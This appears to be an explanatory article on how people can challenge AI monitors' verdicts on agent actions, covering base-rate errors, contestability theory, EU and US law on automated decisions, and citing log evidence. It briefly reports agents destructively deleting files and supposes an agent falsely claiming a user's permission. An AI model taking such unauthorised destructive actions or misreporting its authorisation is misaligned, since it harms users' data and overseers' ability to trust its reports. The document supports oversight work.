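# How the verdicts of AI monitors can be challenged through attached evidence and decomposed scores

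## What a monitor's verdict is and what it takes to challenge one

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions to complete a task, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. A monitor is a second system, usually another AI model, that examines and judges what an agent or its user does. The monitor's decision on a case is its verdict, which may allow the action, block it, flag it for someone to review, or give it a score. Monitors make mistakes, and whether anyone can correct one depends a good deal on what the monitor provides besides the decision.

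Suppose an engineer tells a coding agent to free disk space on a server. The agent proposes a command to delete a directory of old backups. The monitor blocks the command before it runs, giving as its reason that the deletion is irreversible and that nobody authorised it. But earlier in the same session, the engineer had written that backups more than ninety days old could be deleted, and everything in the directory is older than that. The engineer cannot tell from the verdict alone whether the monitor never received that message or gave it no weight.

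Strictness about deletions is reasonable in itself. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that an agent running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) would require the owner's fresh approval for a list of actions including deletions, payments and deployments.

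### Who objects, and to which mistakes

The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and answers for it. In the backup case that means the company, with the engineer speaking for it. A third party is anyone else with a stake in the verdict: a colleague whose files sit on the same disk, say, or an auditor, or a regulator. The agent can object too. One can leave aside whether software has interests of its own, because the practical point is that the agent has the session history to hand and can point to the engineer's message at once. (It is also the very thing that the monitor is there to check, so its objection is worth as much as the evidence that comes with it and no more.)

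These parties mostly run into different errors. A false positive is acceptable behaviour that the monitor blocks or flags, and the agent and operator notice it straight away because the work stops. A false negative is harmful behaviour that the monitor lets through. If the directory instead held the only copy of a colleague's measurements and the monitor allowed the deletion, the colleague would be the one with reason to complain, and her complaint would be about an approval. But she might not know that an agent had deleted her files, or that a monitor had allowed it.

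In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) write that operators need current risk signals, and auditors need the permissions and the policy version in force. An affected outsider may need only the action that involved her, the authority behind it, the responsible organisation's name and a way to get a remedy. They examined 63 public documents on agents, 46 of them research papers, to find out how much of this a reader could reconstruct. Forty clearly described the tools through which an agent acts, and 37 clearly described records of what it did. Only one clearly described a way to challenge an action and get a review, and it was a general design framework with no running agent. A single coder made these judgements, on documents chosen for their detail, and companies may well have channels that they do not write about. Even so, an outsider can make little use of an appeal route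 she cannot find.

### What a block is worth

Harmful actions are rare, and this has an awkward consequence for anyone reading a monitor's blocks. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor blocks 8 of the 10. It also wrongly blocks 0.5% of the other 9,990, which comes to about 50. That makes 58 blocks, of which 8 are right:

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{blocked})=\frac{0.8\times 0.001}{0.8\times 0.001+0.005\times 0.999}\approx 0.14$$

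The same monitor is right about 99.5% of the 10,000 actions, so an operator could advertise it as 99.5% accurate even though six of every seven blocks are mistakes. The share of mistaken blocks is this high mainly because harmful actions are rare. With 100 harmful actions instead of 10, and the same two error rates, about 62% of the blocks would be right.

So a blocked operator is probably in the right, but that does not settle any particular case. A reviewer (the person or separate system that decides whether a challenged verdict stands) who released all 58 actions would release the 8 harmful ones too. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish information that shows a serious possibility of error, which may be enough to trigger a review, from information that is enough to overturn the decision. In the example, the base rate alone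 arguably justifies reviewing every block, but it cannot justify reversing any of them. To reverse the block on the backup deletion, the reviewer needs evidence that distinguishes it from the 8 harmful actions, such as the engineer's message.

Of the 9,942 actions the monitor allowed, 2 were harmful, or about one in 5,000. That rate is too low to justify a review of any allowed action on its own. The colleague who lost her measurements needs specific evidence that this deletion harmed her, and she is the person least likely to have the log.

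### Explanation, justification and contestability

A monitor is transparent to the extent that outsiders can see how it works, including its instructions, its rules and perhaps its model. An explanation describes how the monitor reached a particular verdict. A justification gives reasons why the verdict is acceptable under some norm, such as a law or a company policy. A verdict is contestable if somebody can challenge it and get it changed.

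Diakopoulos (2026), in *Arguing with AI*, separates explanation from justification with the example of a bank that turns down a loan. The explanation is that the applicant's debt-to-income ratio exceeds a threshold, and the justification is that lending above that threshold breaks the bank's responsible-lending policy. The applicant can dispute the explanation on the facts, by arguing that the bank has her ratio wrong, or the justification on the norms, by arguing that a fair-lending rule outranks the policy. The engineer in the backup case disputes the facts. He accepts the rule against destroying data without permission but says he gave it.

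A person can have an explanation of a decision and still be unable to challenge it. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes someone who learns that her risk score was 0.73 but cannot verify the score, test alternatives, or produce evidence against it. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) points out that explanation methods address how a system reached a decision, whereas a challenge usually depends on whether the system followed the rules in reaching it. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that understanding why a decision is correct serves contestability better than openness about an algorithm's inner workings.

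That position is attractive for monitors built on large neural networks, since few people could read their inner workings anyway. The risk is that a language model can write a persuasive rationale, or explanation of its verdict, for nearly anything. A faithful rationale names the considerations that actually produced the verdict. If the monitor blocked the deletion because the path contained the word "backups", but its rationale discussed authorisation, the engineer could refute every line of the rationale without addressing the real cause of the block.

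Contestation also differs from recourse, which means learning what to change so that the next decision comes out differently. Advice to ask for confirmation before deleting anything is recourse, because it presupposes that the block was correct. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) make the same distinction in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, where recourse assumes that the decision was valid and contestation presumes that it may have been wrong.

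Researchers call a system that people can challenge in this way *contestable AI*, but they disagree about how much the term covers. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) applies it to a system's whole life, including its design. Its framework (the one clear case in Shi and DiFranzo's count) has five features: built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour, interactive control over decisions, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools with which affected people or third parties can scrutinise the system. It also includes six development practices, such as quality checks after deployment and third-party oversight. Huang and Grote define the term much more narrowly, counting only information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, because they think justifying a model's deployment requires different information. Their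 definition suits a dispute over one blocked command better than it suits an operator who meets the same bad rule every day and wants it changed.

### What a challenge needs

A challenge is a claim that a verdict is wrong and a reason why. An appeal is the procedure for deciding a challenge. Diakopoulos divides an idealised dispute into six steps. Somebody discovers a harmful decision, may ask the system for an explanation, considers whether a challenge is warranted, and then argues for a different outcome. The system may answer with a justification. The dispute is then resolved, and either the decision stands or something changes. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) examined dozens of real disputes and found them messier, with operators denying responsibility, playing down the harm, withholding information and stalling.

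A challenger needs notice of the verdict, grounds on which to attack it, someone able to change it, and a remedy. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, found a similar sequence in 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics, though the submissions disagreed about what the review should look like and none detailed how a person would request one. Stewart's account of how challenges fail illustrates why each part matters. Some people get no reason, or a reason without evidence. Others have evidence but nowhere to take it, can appeal but have no stated standard for winning, or win but never have the record corrected.

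The engineer knows about the verdict because his task has stopped. He is more likely to have trouble with the review. A reviewer who sees only the monitor's one-line reason can only guess again from the same material. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) therefore recommends guaranteed access to the record, and rules that stop the provider from choosing which cases the reviewer may hear. As a remedy, the engineer mostly wants the command to run. No comparable remedy exists for the colleague whose data are gone, who may have to settle for compensation or a changed rule.

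Stewart looked at 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Among those that had ended, challengers with at least some access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, and challengers with none succeeded in 1 of 11. Stewart warns that this difference almost certainly reflects which cases reach court. The coding may also exaggerate it, because in borderline cases Stewart recorded partial access if the plaintiffs could state a specific, testable claim about the system, and plaintiffs who can do that probably have the stronger case anyway. The results are consistent with the view that a challenger needs evidence, but they are a poor guide to how much it helps.

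The natural place to keep a monitor's evidence is the verdict record, which stores the verdict with its evidence, scores and rationale, and the version of the rules that the monitor applied. Evidence here means material from the case that somebody can check against its source, such as a logged command or a user's message. Each score is for one criterion, a question that the monitor must answer about the case and score separately, such as whether the operator authorised the action. A decomposed score is an overall score calculated from these separate scores by a stated rule.

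### The grounds of challenge

Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, list kinds of argument that a person might bring against an automated decision, including factual errors, wrongly chosen or wrongly applied norms, and appeals to values. For a monitor's verdict, five grounds cover most of the territory:

- A wrong fact. The monitor took the directory for live customer data, and it holds backups.
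- A misapplied criterion. The monitor had it on record that a second copy exists on another machine, and still scored the deletion as irreversible.
- An overlooked permission. The engineer had said that old backups could go.
- A bad criterion. The rules block every deletion of a whole directory, whatever is in it, and the monitor applied them correctly.
- A faulty procedure. The monitor worked from a log with the early messages cut off, or from last month's rules.

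In the case of the overlooked permission, the monitor may have made no error with the material it had. Freiesleben and colleagues formalize this situation for decisions such as loans, and their scheme also applies to monitors. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that an action is harmful given the material $x$, and let the monitor block the action whenever $p(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The monitor can follow this rule perfectly and still block a harmless action. If adding the engineer's message $e$ gives a probability $p(x,e)$ at or below $\tau$, Freiesleben and colleagues call the message overruling evidence, and the verdict should change even though the original calculation was correct. They base this on an old principle that a belief should take account of all the available evidence.

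They also offer a way to measure arbitrariness. Suppose ten models, all equally good as far as anyone can tell, judge the backup deletion, and seven block it while three allow it. Whichever answer the evidence supports, at least three models are wrong. If the company's monitor is in effect a random pick from such a group, the estimated chance that its verdict is mistaken is at least 30%. That would be a good reason for a review, but again no reason to prefer one answer over the other.

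Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the challenger and the decision maker both want a correct decision, and they leave open what happens when their goals differ. Huang and Grote treat the relationship as adversarial from the start, mainly because an institution may prefer that nobody finds its errors. The assumption of a shared goal also fits agents poorly, because a malfunctioning agent that challenges a verdict might report a permission that nobody gave. The engineer's message therefore counts as evidence only if the reviewer can find it in a log that the agent could not have edited.

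The grounds for a complaint also determine who can resolve it. Anyone with the log can settle whether the engineer gave permission. A complaint that the criterion itself is bad has to go to whoever writes the rules, and even if it succeeds, the command may stay blocked that day.

### Why expose the reasoning, and why not

The plainest reason to challenge a monitor's verdicts is to correct errors, and a monitor whose blocks are wrong six times in seven makes many. Seeing the monitor's reasoning also helps to assign responsibility. The fault lies with whoever connected the two systems if the engineer's message never reached the monitor, and with the monitor's developer if the monitor received it but didn't use it. Another reason is fairness to the people whom monitors judge. A couple of the submissions that Lyons and colleagues read describe the ability to contest a weighty decision as a democratic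 right, while many others describe it as a means to ends such as accountability or personal autonomy. European data protection law grants a right to contest some fully automated decisions.

Challenges can also improve the criteria. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025) note in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* that patterns in what people contest can reveal blind spots in a system's design. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* notes that even a single challenge can uncover a systemic error. If thirty engineers complain in one month about blocked backup deletions, the operator has reason to review the criterion, even if half of the complaints turn out to be wrong.

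*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that oversight can be expensive and can undermine the autonomy that makes agents worth deploying. Aler Tubella and colleagues partly address this by suggesting that an organisation always keep thorough records but check a decision against its formal rules only when somebody contests it. How much delay is acceptable depends on the action. Moreira and colleagues point to systems, such as trading bots, that act faster than any person could intervene. Deleting a backup, however, can usually wait an hour.

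Providing evidence can conflict with confidentiality. A full log may contain passwords or a colleague's private messages, and a company may regard its rules as trade secrets. Shi and DiFranzo propose giving each audience its own limited view of one underlying record, which helps more with the private messages than with the trade secrets. The remaining worry is gaming, which means changing what a criterion measures without changing what it should track. Huang and Grote concede that people who understand how a model decides can adjust themselves to suit it, and add that the already privileged are better placed to do so.

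## What the law requires when an automated decision affects a person

The law on contesting automated decisions developed around refused loans, dismissals and closed accounts. It protects people, so it can do little for an AI agent that a monitor has blocked. But courts applying it have had to decide what a company owes a person its software has judged, how much of a scoring method the company must reveal, and whether it can refuse to reveal anything by claiming a trade secret.

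### Article 22 and its safeguards

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. The law calls that person the data subject and calls whoever decides why and how to use the data the controller. Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment that involves no human.

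A controller may still decide by software alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under Article 22(3), a controller that relies on the contract or on consent must offer at least human intervention, a chance for the person to state their point of view, and a way to contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

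That list does not include an explanation. The word appears in recital 71, in the GDPR's preamble, but recitals are not binding on their own, so lawyers argued for years over whether the regulation contained a right to an explanation. Article 15(1)(h), which is binding, lets a person demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, along with its significance and likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to provide the same information unprompted when it obtains the data, but none of the three articles defines "meaningful".

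### When a score counts as a decision

A company can try to avoid Article 22 by splitting the work, so that one firm's software calculates a score and another firm's employee acts on it. When a lender turned down an applicant known as OQ, the German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a probability that OQ would repay, and that the lender had made the decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, rejected the argument. It held that the agency itself makes an automated decision when it generates a score on which a lender then "draws strongly", according to *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a summary by the law firm Bristows. The court also read Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. It was worried about a gap in protection,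 because if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ would have to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender would not know how the score was produced.

Many monitors produce scores, so this matters for them. Suppose a security analyst suspends nearly every user whom a monitor scores above 0.9, and rarely opens the logs. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the score is arguably the decision, and the analyst's involvement does not take it outside Article 22. It is less clear whether the firm that built the monitor would have any duties. SCHUFA was a controller that kept its own data on people, whereas a firm that runs a monitor only on a customer's instructions is usually a "processor" under the GDPR, and most of the duties stay with the customer.

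### What counts as an adequate explanation

SCHUFA left open what the explanation must contain. That question reached the court after a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that showed very good credit.

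The explanation CK received appeared to contradict the decision. The Vienna court hearing her case appointed an expert, who thought the company owed her at least the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. The court feared that without a check like this a controller could supply false information.

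In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives a genuine right to an explanation. The controller must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" in using the person's data to reach the result, even if the system is complicated. The main purpose is to let the person use the rights in Article 22(3), because somebody who cannot understand the reasons for a decision can hardly contest it.

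The judges did not adopt the expert's list. They held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. They suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. They were stricter about the contradiction in CK's case, holding that if the score behind the refusal differed from the one the company had sent her, she was entitled to see the real profile and to have the difference explained.

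A statement about what would have changed the result can help a person get a different result next time or find an error in the current one. If the company tells CK that she would have passed with a longer history at one address, she mostly learns how to get a different result next time. But if she has lived there for ten years and the company has recorded two, she can use the same statement to find the error. A monitor's equivalent might be that it would have allowed the deletion if it had found an instruction from the user permitting it. This helps an engineer who gave that instruction much more than one who disagrees with the rule.

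She can also check the inputs separately. The opening words of Article 15(1) entitle people to see the personal data that a controller holds on them, and the CJEU treated the credit profile the company had generated as personal data. A person can therefore ask for the facts and the score as well as the explanation, and compare them.

### How courts weigh trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that a trade secret entitled it to withhold anything beyond what it had already sent. Austrian law supported this position because it generally excluded access that would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. A controller that considers the information protected must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when the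 explanation would expose other people's data.

The judges relied partly on recital 63 of the GDPR. Under that recital, access should not harm trade secrets, but protecting them cannot justify refusing all information. The judges also drew on earlier case law that allows a national court to see personal data in full and then pass all or part of it to the other side. A company might therefore have to show the court its monitor's complete instructions, while the suspended user receives only the rule that counted against him. This protects a secret better than open disclosure and lets someone outside the company compare the explanation with the system. But the judges described the procedure as applying to information the person would otherwise be entitled to receive, so material outside the explanation may never reach the national court.

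In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority issued draft guidance on applying these requirements. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) describes the draft, which covers the content, timing and presentation of explanations and was open for comment until 26 May.

### The Uber fine

The same authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), has since applied Article 22 to a case that looks much like automated monitoring. In August 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the decision. The complaints came from 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. When Uber's software flagged suspected fraud, it temporarily deactivated the driver's account. Low customer ratings also led to temporary deactivation,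 and persistently low ones to permanent deactivation. Drivers lost their income through Uber while they were deactivated.

The AP found that Uber had broken the prohibition on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about how the decisions worked. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), published by the French regulator that received the original complaint, explains that no human took part in the deactivations and that drivers were significantly affected because they could no longer take rides and earn money. The finding covered temporary deactivation on suspicion of fraud as well as permanent removal, so a company probably cannot avoid the prohibition by calling an automatic suspension "provisional".

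Uber has stopped the practice and appealed. The European Data Protection Board reported on 8 October 2026 that no court had made a final decision, so the findings are a regulator's view of the law and may be overturned. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites an analysis which found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or were still being challenged. It also puts the Uber fine at about 1.85% of the company's 2025 worldwide turnover, against a legal maximum of 4%.

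### What makes human review meaningful

If a human genuinely makes the decision before its consequence takes effect, the decision is not solely automated and Article 22(1) of the GDPR does not apply. If software lawfully makes the decision under one of the exceptions, Article 22(3) still entitles the affected person to human intervention afterwards. Nominal human involvement is not enough in either case. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the human should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

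The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) took a similar position in draft guidance that it opened for comment in March 2025. According to PPC Land, the draft requires reviewers to have real authority to overrule the algorithm and to use that authority when the case warrants it. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on tools for meaningful human intervention* (2025) adds that the draft distinguishes substantive from symbolic oversight and covers human factors, technology and design, process, and governance. The AP announced the finished guidance that July in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025).

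The requirement a monitoring system can most easily fail is that the reviewer consider the relevant data, since a reviewer may have full power to lift a suspension but see only a score and a one-line reason. An auditor could check how often reviewers overrule the monitor. If most of the monitor's blocks are mistakes, as in the earlier example, a rate near zero would be suspicious. But an auditor who didn't know the monitor's error rate could conclude little from a low overrule rate, because reviewers would also rarely overrule a very accurate monitor.

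### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates a second right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision about a person on the output of a "high-risk" AI system, a category that includes many uses of AI in employment, education, credit and law enforcement. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that the person can then obtain clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The organisation that used the system must provide this explanation, and the system's developer only has to supply the information needed to write it.

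Article 86 is broader than Article 22 in that the decision need not be solely automated. If an employer reads an AI system's report, considers it and then dismisses somebody, the decision falls outside Article 22 but may fall within Article 86. Article 86 is narrower in other respects, since it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, covers only the listed uses, and contains no right to contest the decision.

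On the face of the text, Article 86 of the AI Act is in force, but its status is hard to establish. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed much of the Act because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended timetable, under which the Act applies generally from 2 August 2026. Article 86 is not among the listed exceptions.

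The right in Article 86 depends on a system being high-risk. Article 6(2), which classifies the uses listed in Annex III as high-risk, does not apply until 2 December 2027. The more natural reading is that no system is legally high-risk on this ground until then, so the right does not yet apply. A counterargument is that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that list already exists. Given this uncertainty, a cautious company would prepare explanations now, while a claimant would be safer relying on the GDPR. The Act's requirement that high-risk systems allow effective human oversight is also postponed.

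This amendment is separate from the GDPR changes that the European Commission also proposed in November 2025 under the name Digital Omnibus. PPC Land reports that those changes would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a set of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and would state expressly that a controller may use software to make a decision even if a human could have made it. In August 2026 this was still a proposal, and Article 22 had not been amended. The regulation that did pass does not change the GDPR, apart from two provisions on using personal data to detect bias and to test AI systems.

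### Credit refusals, secret scores and Colorado

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 22. It has a patchwork of duties, and the oldest and most precise of them concern credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns somebody down must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender actually considered or scored, though the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. (Choosing the principal reasons from a numerical score takes some arithmetic, which belongs with the discussion of decomposed scores.)

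The Fair Credit Reporting Act also gives people a way to correct errors. If a lender or employer makes a decision against someone based on a report from a credit or background-check agency, it must tell them so and name the agency. The person can then get a free copy of the report and dispute its contents, and the agency must normally investigate within 30 days. This comes close to what the engineer with the blocked deletion needs. Neither statute gives anyone the right to have an accurate report weighed differently.

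The Constitution sets a broader rule for public bodies, which may not deprive people of life, liberty or property without due process of law. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), judges weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of error and the likely value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost. A federal court in Texas applied these principles to scores calculated by secret methods in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The district rated teachers by their pupils' test results, using a private company's software, and could dismiss those with low scores. The company treated its source code and methods as trade secrets, so neither the teachers nor the district could recalculate the scores, and the district did not check them.

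The court allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go to trial but rejected their other constitutional claims. Data-entry mistakes or faulty code could have produced a wrong score, and a teacher had no way to find out. The district did not promptly correct errors that came to light, because redoing the analysis to fix one score could change every other teacher's score. In the court's view, if a public body bases important employment decisions on algorithms too secret for due process, the remedy is to stop the policy, not to make the company reveal its secrets. The case settled before trial later that year, and the district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores remained unverifiable. The ruling does not bind other courts.

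Colorado has gone further than most states. Its 2024 law on high-risk AI systems covered decisions in areas such as employment, lending, housing and health care. After an adverse decision, an organisation would have had to tell the person the principal reasons and how the AI system contributed, let them correct wrong data, and offer an appeal, with human review if technically feasible. In August 2025 the legislature delayed the start date from February to 30 June 2026, after failing in the same session to replace much of the law. Because the statute is so unsettled, the 2024 text illustrates what such a right might contain but may not reflect what a Colorado resident can claim in December 2026.

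The rules that Colorado's attorney general made under the state's separate privacy law took effect in July 2023 and set an unusually exact test for human review. People can opt out of profiling that feeds into certain important decisions. A company must honor the opt-out if no human takes part or if a human only looks over the result. It may refuse only if a human meaningfully considers the available data or the output and has authority to change or influence the outcome. The privacy law does not cover people acting as employees, so the rules would not help an engineer suspended at work.

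### How far these rights reach a monitor's verdict

A blocked agent has none of these rights, because the GDPR protects only natural persons. That excludes both software and the company that runs the agent. The engineer is a data subject, but he loses an afternoon at most when a monitor stops one command, and a court seems unlikely to treat that as similar to a refused loan.

His legal position changes if the verdict is about him. Suppose he is a freelancer, and after the blocked deletion the monitor suspends his account on suspicion of sabotage, so he can no longer do his paid work. Something similar happened to the Uber drivers when software monitored their conduct, inferred dishonesty and cut off their income. If no human took a real part in the decision, the company would have to show that an exception applied, perhaps by arguing that the suspension was necessary for the contract. It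 would then have to provide human intervention and a way for him to contest the decision.

An adequate explanation in his case might be a few sentences stating that the monitor used his messages and the agent's commands from a particular session, that it classified a deletion as unauthorised and destructive, and that a recorded permission would have changed the result. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, he probably could not demand the monitor's model weights, and sending him only the weights would not fulfil the duty to explain.

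People who lose access to a chatbot or a coding tool fall somewhere in between. A hobbyist would struggle to show a significant effect, while someone who runs a business through the account has a much better argument. Even where Article 22 does not apply, the right of access may still apply. If a credit profile is personal data, a flag or risk score attached to a named user plausibly is too, in which case the user can ask to see it, subject to other people's rights. The EU's Digital Services Act separately gives users of online platforms rights to be given reasons and to complain.

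The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. A monitor that checks an agent's commands and also tells managers which employees give agents risky instructions may well qualify, and Article 86 would then apply once the classification takes effect. A monitor built only to check commands does not obviously qualify. In the United States, a suspension by a private company raises no issue of constitutional due process, and the credit laws are irrelevant to most of these cases.

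These laws give the least protection to the colleague whose measurements an agent deleted. The monitor approved a command and made no decision about her in particular, and her measurements may not be personal data. The laws mostly address people whom a system has judged unfavourably, so they offer little to someone harmed because it approved something else.

### Whether a lawful explanation helps anyone contest

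The ruling in CK's case has had a mixed reception. Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, argues that it may calm people without helping them resist. The controller decides what the explanation says and has an obvious interest in avoiding blame. Several contradictory explanations may fit a complex model's behaviour, so the controller can offer the most soothing one. On Metikoš's reading, the ruling excludes technical detail, so outsiders can hardly check the explanation. He also cites research showing that people value being heard even when it doesn't affect the outcome, which makes a courteous explanation an effective way to end a dispute that the person should have won.

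He expects the trade-secret procedure to cause delay too, because regulators are already overstretched. CK's case offers some support for this. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company had not explained itself properly. That ruling became final, but CK was still trying to enforce it more than five years later, when the CJEU answered the Vienna court's questions.

Metikoš's conclusion that the GDPR provides a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one seems too strong. The CJEU required an explanation of the principles "actually applied", and it told the company to account for the gap between the score it had sent CK and the result it had used. A false explanation would breach that duty. It is also debatable whether the CJEU excluded technical detail. It held that a formula alone is not enough, which does not forbid a controller, or perhaps a national court, from adding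 one to a readable explanation.

His argument about proof is stronger. CK could tell that something was wrong because the company had sent her a good score but the phone operator had rejected her. If the company had sent her a plausible story and a bad score to match, she would have had no reason to doubt it. The expert wanted her to have a comparison list so that she could check, but the judges declined to give it to her. The Texas court, by contrast, treated the teachers' inability to verify their scores as a possible violation in itself. Metikoš makes the same point more briefly in *Dun & Bradstreet*, where he calls the judgment a pyrrhic victory that both strengthens and weakens people's ability to assess these systems.

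Mike (2026) treats explainable AI as legally necessary under the GDPR for a disclosure to support a challenge, but insufficient without genuine human oversight, rights to challenge and prior assessments of a system's impact. On that view, CK's remedy was not limited to an explanation, because Article 22(3) also entitles her to human review of the decision. The point is fair, but the reviewer may have only the controller's account to examine.

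Metikoš would prefer courts to read Article 86 of the AI Act as requiring models simple enough to explain reliably, at least where the stakes are high. That could work for a credit score built from a dozen factors. It would be hard to meet for a monitor that has to read a long session of commands and messages, because the systems that can do this are mostly large language models. A more modest requirement for those systems is that the explanation cite particular messages and log entries that the suspended person can check.

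## Attaching evidence to a verdict

A verdict on a long agent session usually depends on only a few of its messages and commands. To check why the monitor blocked his deletion, the engineer needs to know which ones it used and where to find them.

### From a log to a cited finding

The operator's software first splits the log into units and gives each an identifier. A unit might be a message, a paragraph of a long reply, or a command together with its result, since a command alone shows only that the agent tried something. The identifiers must stay the same when the log is shortened or reformatted, or "unit 3" could mean one message in the monitor's copy and another in the engineer's.

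Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools* describes working software that numbers the messages in a log before a model reads them, continues the numbering when the log needs several passes, and turns the references in the model's answer into pointers to the original messages. A reader can click a reference to open the message, according to other Meridian Labs documentation. The software is part of Inspect Scout, an open-source framework that the UK AI Security Institute built with Meridian Labs, according to NIST, the US standards agency.

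The next step is to select the units that bear on the question. Word searches take little compute but are crude. *DynaRev* (2026), a benchmark for web agents whose users change their instructions partway, uses word matching only to find candidates. A separate verifier then judges whether a candidate supports the claim, and if none does, the claim stays unverified. In the backup case, a search for "backups" would miss the permission if the engineer had written "anything over ninety days old in there can go". A monitor that finds nothing should therefore report only that it found no permission, since it may have missed one.

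The attached evidence should cover how the agent reached its decision as well as the facts it used. *HANSEL* (2026), a system for checking web agents' answers, treats both as evidence, so a search filter and a price on a page can both count. It also counts text that the agent saw even if the page has since changed. A monitor judging a proposed deletion should likewise store the directory listing as it stood when the agent proposed it.

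Each finding then needs a stored link to its units. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without one, using 64 actions from saved agent runs in a simulated bank. In one run, the agent read a bill, paid the account named on it, and gave "in-3" as the basis for the payment. Two language models had to work out which record the agent had cited. In 28 cases, they could know this only from a table matching labels such as "in-3" to records.

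Without the table, the models should have declined to answer in those 28 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made an unsupported claim in 26 of them, 22 of which happened to be correct, and GPT-5.6 Luna made 21 unsupported claims. When the researchers supplied the table, unsupported claims fell to 4 for Sonnet and 5 for Luna. A test that only marked answers right or wrong would have given Sonnet credit for its 22 correct guesses, and a reviewer could not have told those guesses from real findings.

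A simple program that matched text and looked up labels got all 64 cases right, with or without the table. The language models still got 12 to 16 of them wrong with the table. The cases come from one simulated bank and involve only exact text and labels, but a program looks like the better checker for that kind of question.

In the last step, a program opens the cited unit and rejects the finding if the quoted words don't appear there exactly. This catches invented quotations, which are a familiar problem in law. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) identified more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations. Its best checking agent reliably caught cases that did not exist, but struggled with misquotations and misrepresented content. Misquotations should be easier to catch in a log, because the operator has the full text.

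Misrepresentation is still hard to catch, because a monitor can quote a message accurately but out of context. For example, it could quote "backups can be deleted" from a message that reads "nobody has told me whether backups can be deleted". The reviewer should therefore see the whole message and the messages around it. Even a fair quotation may not be what produced the verdict, and finding out whether it did requires separate tests.

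### The verdict record

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends logging the task, the authority behind each action, its inputs and outputs, and the rule used to decide on it. Anyone challenging the decision also needs the evidence against it, a list of what the monitor could not see, and somewhere to appeal. The table below is an invented record for the backup deletion. It assumes the session was too long for the monitor and the operator's software cut the earliest messages.

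| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
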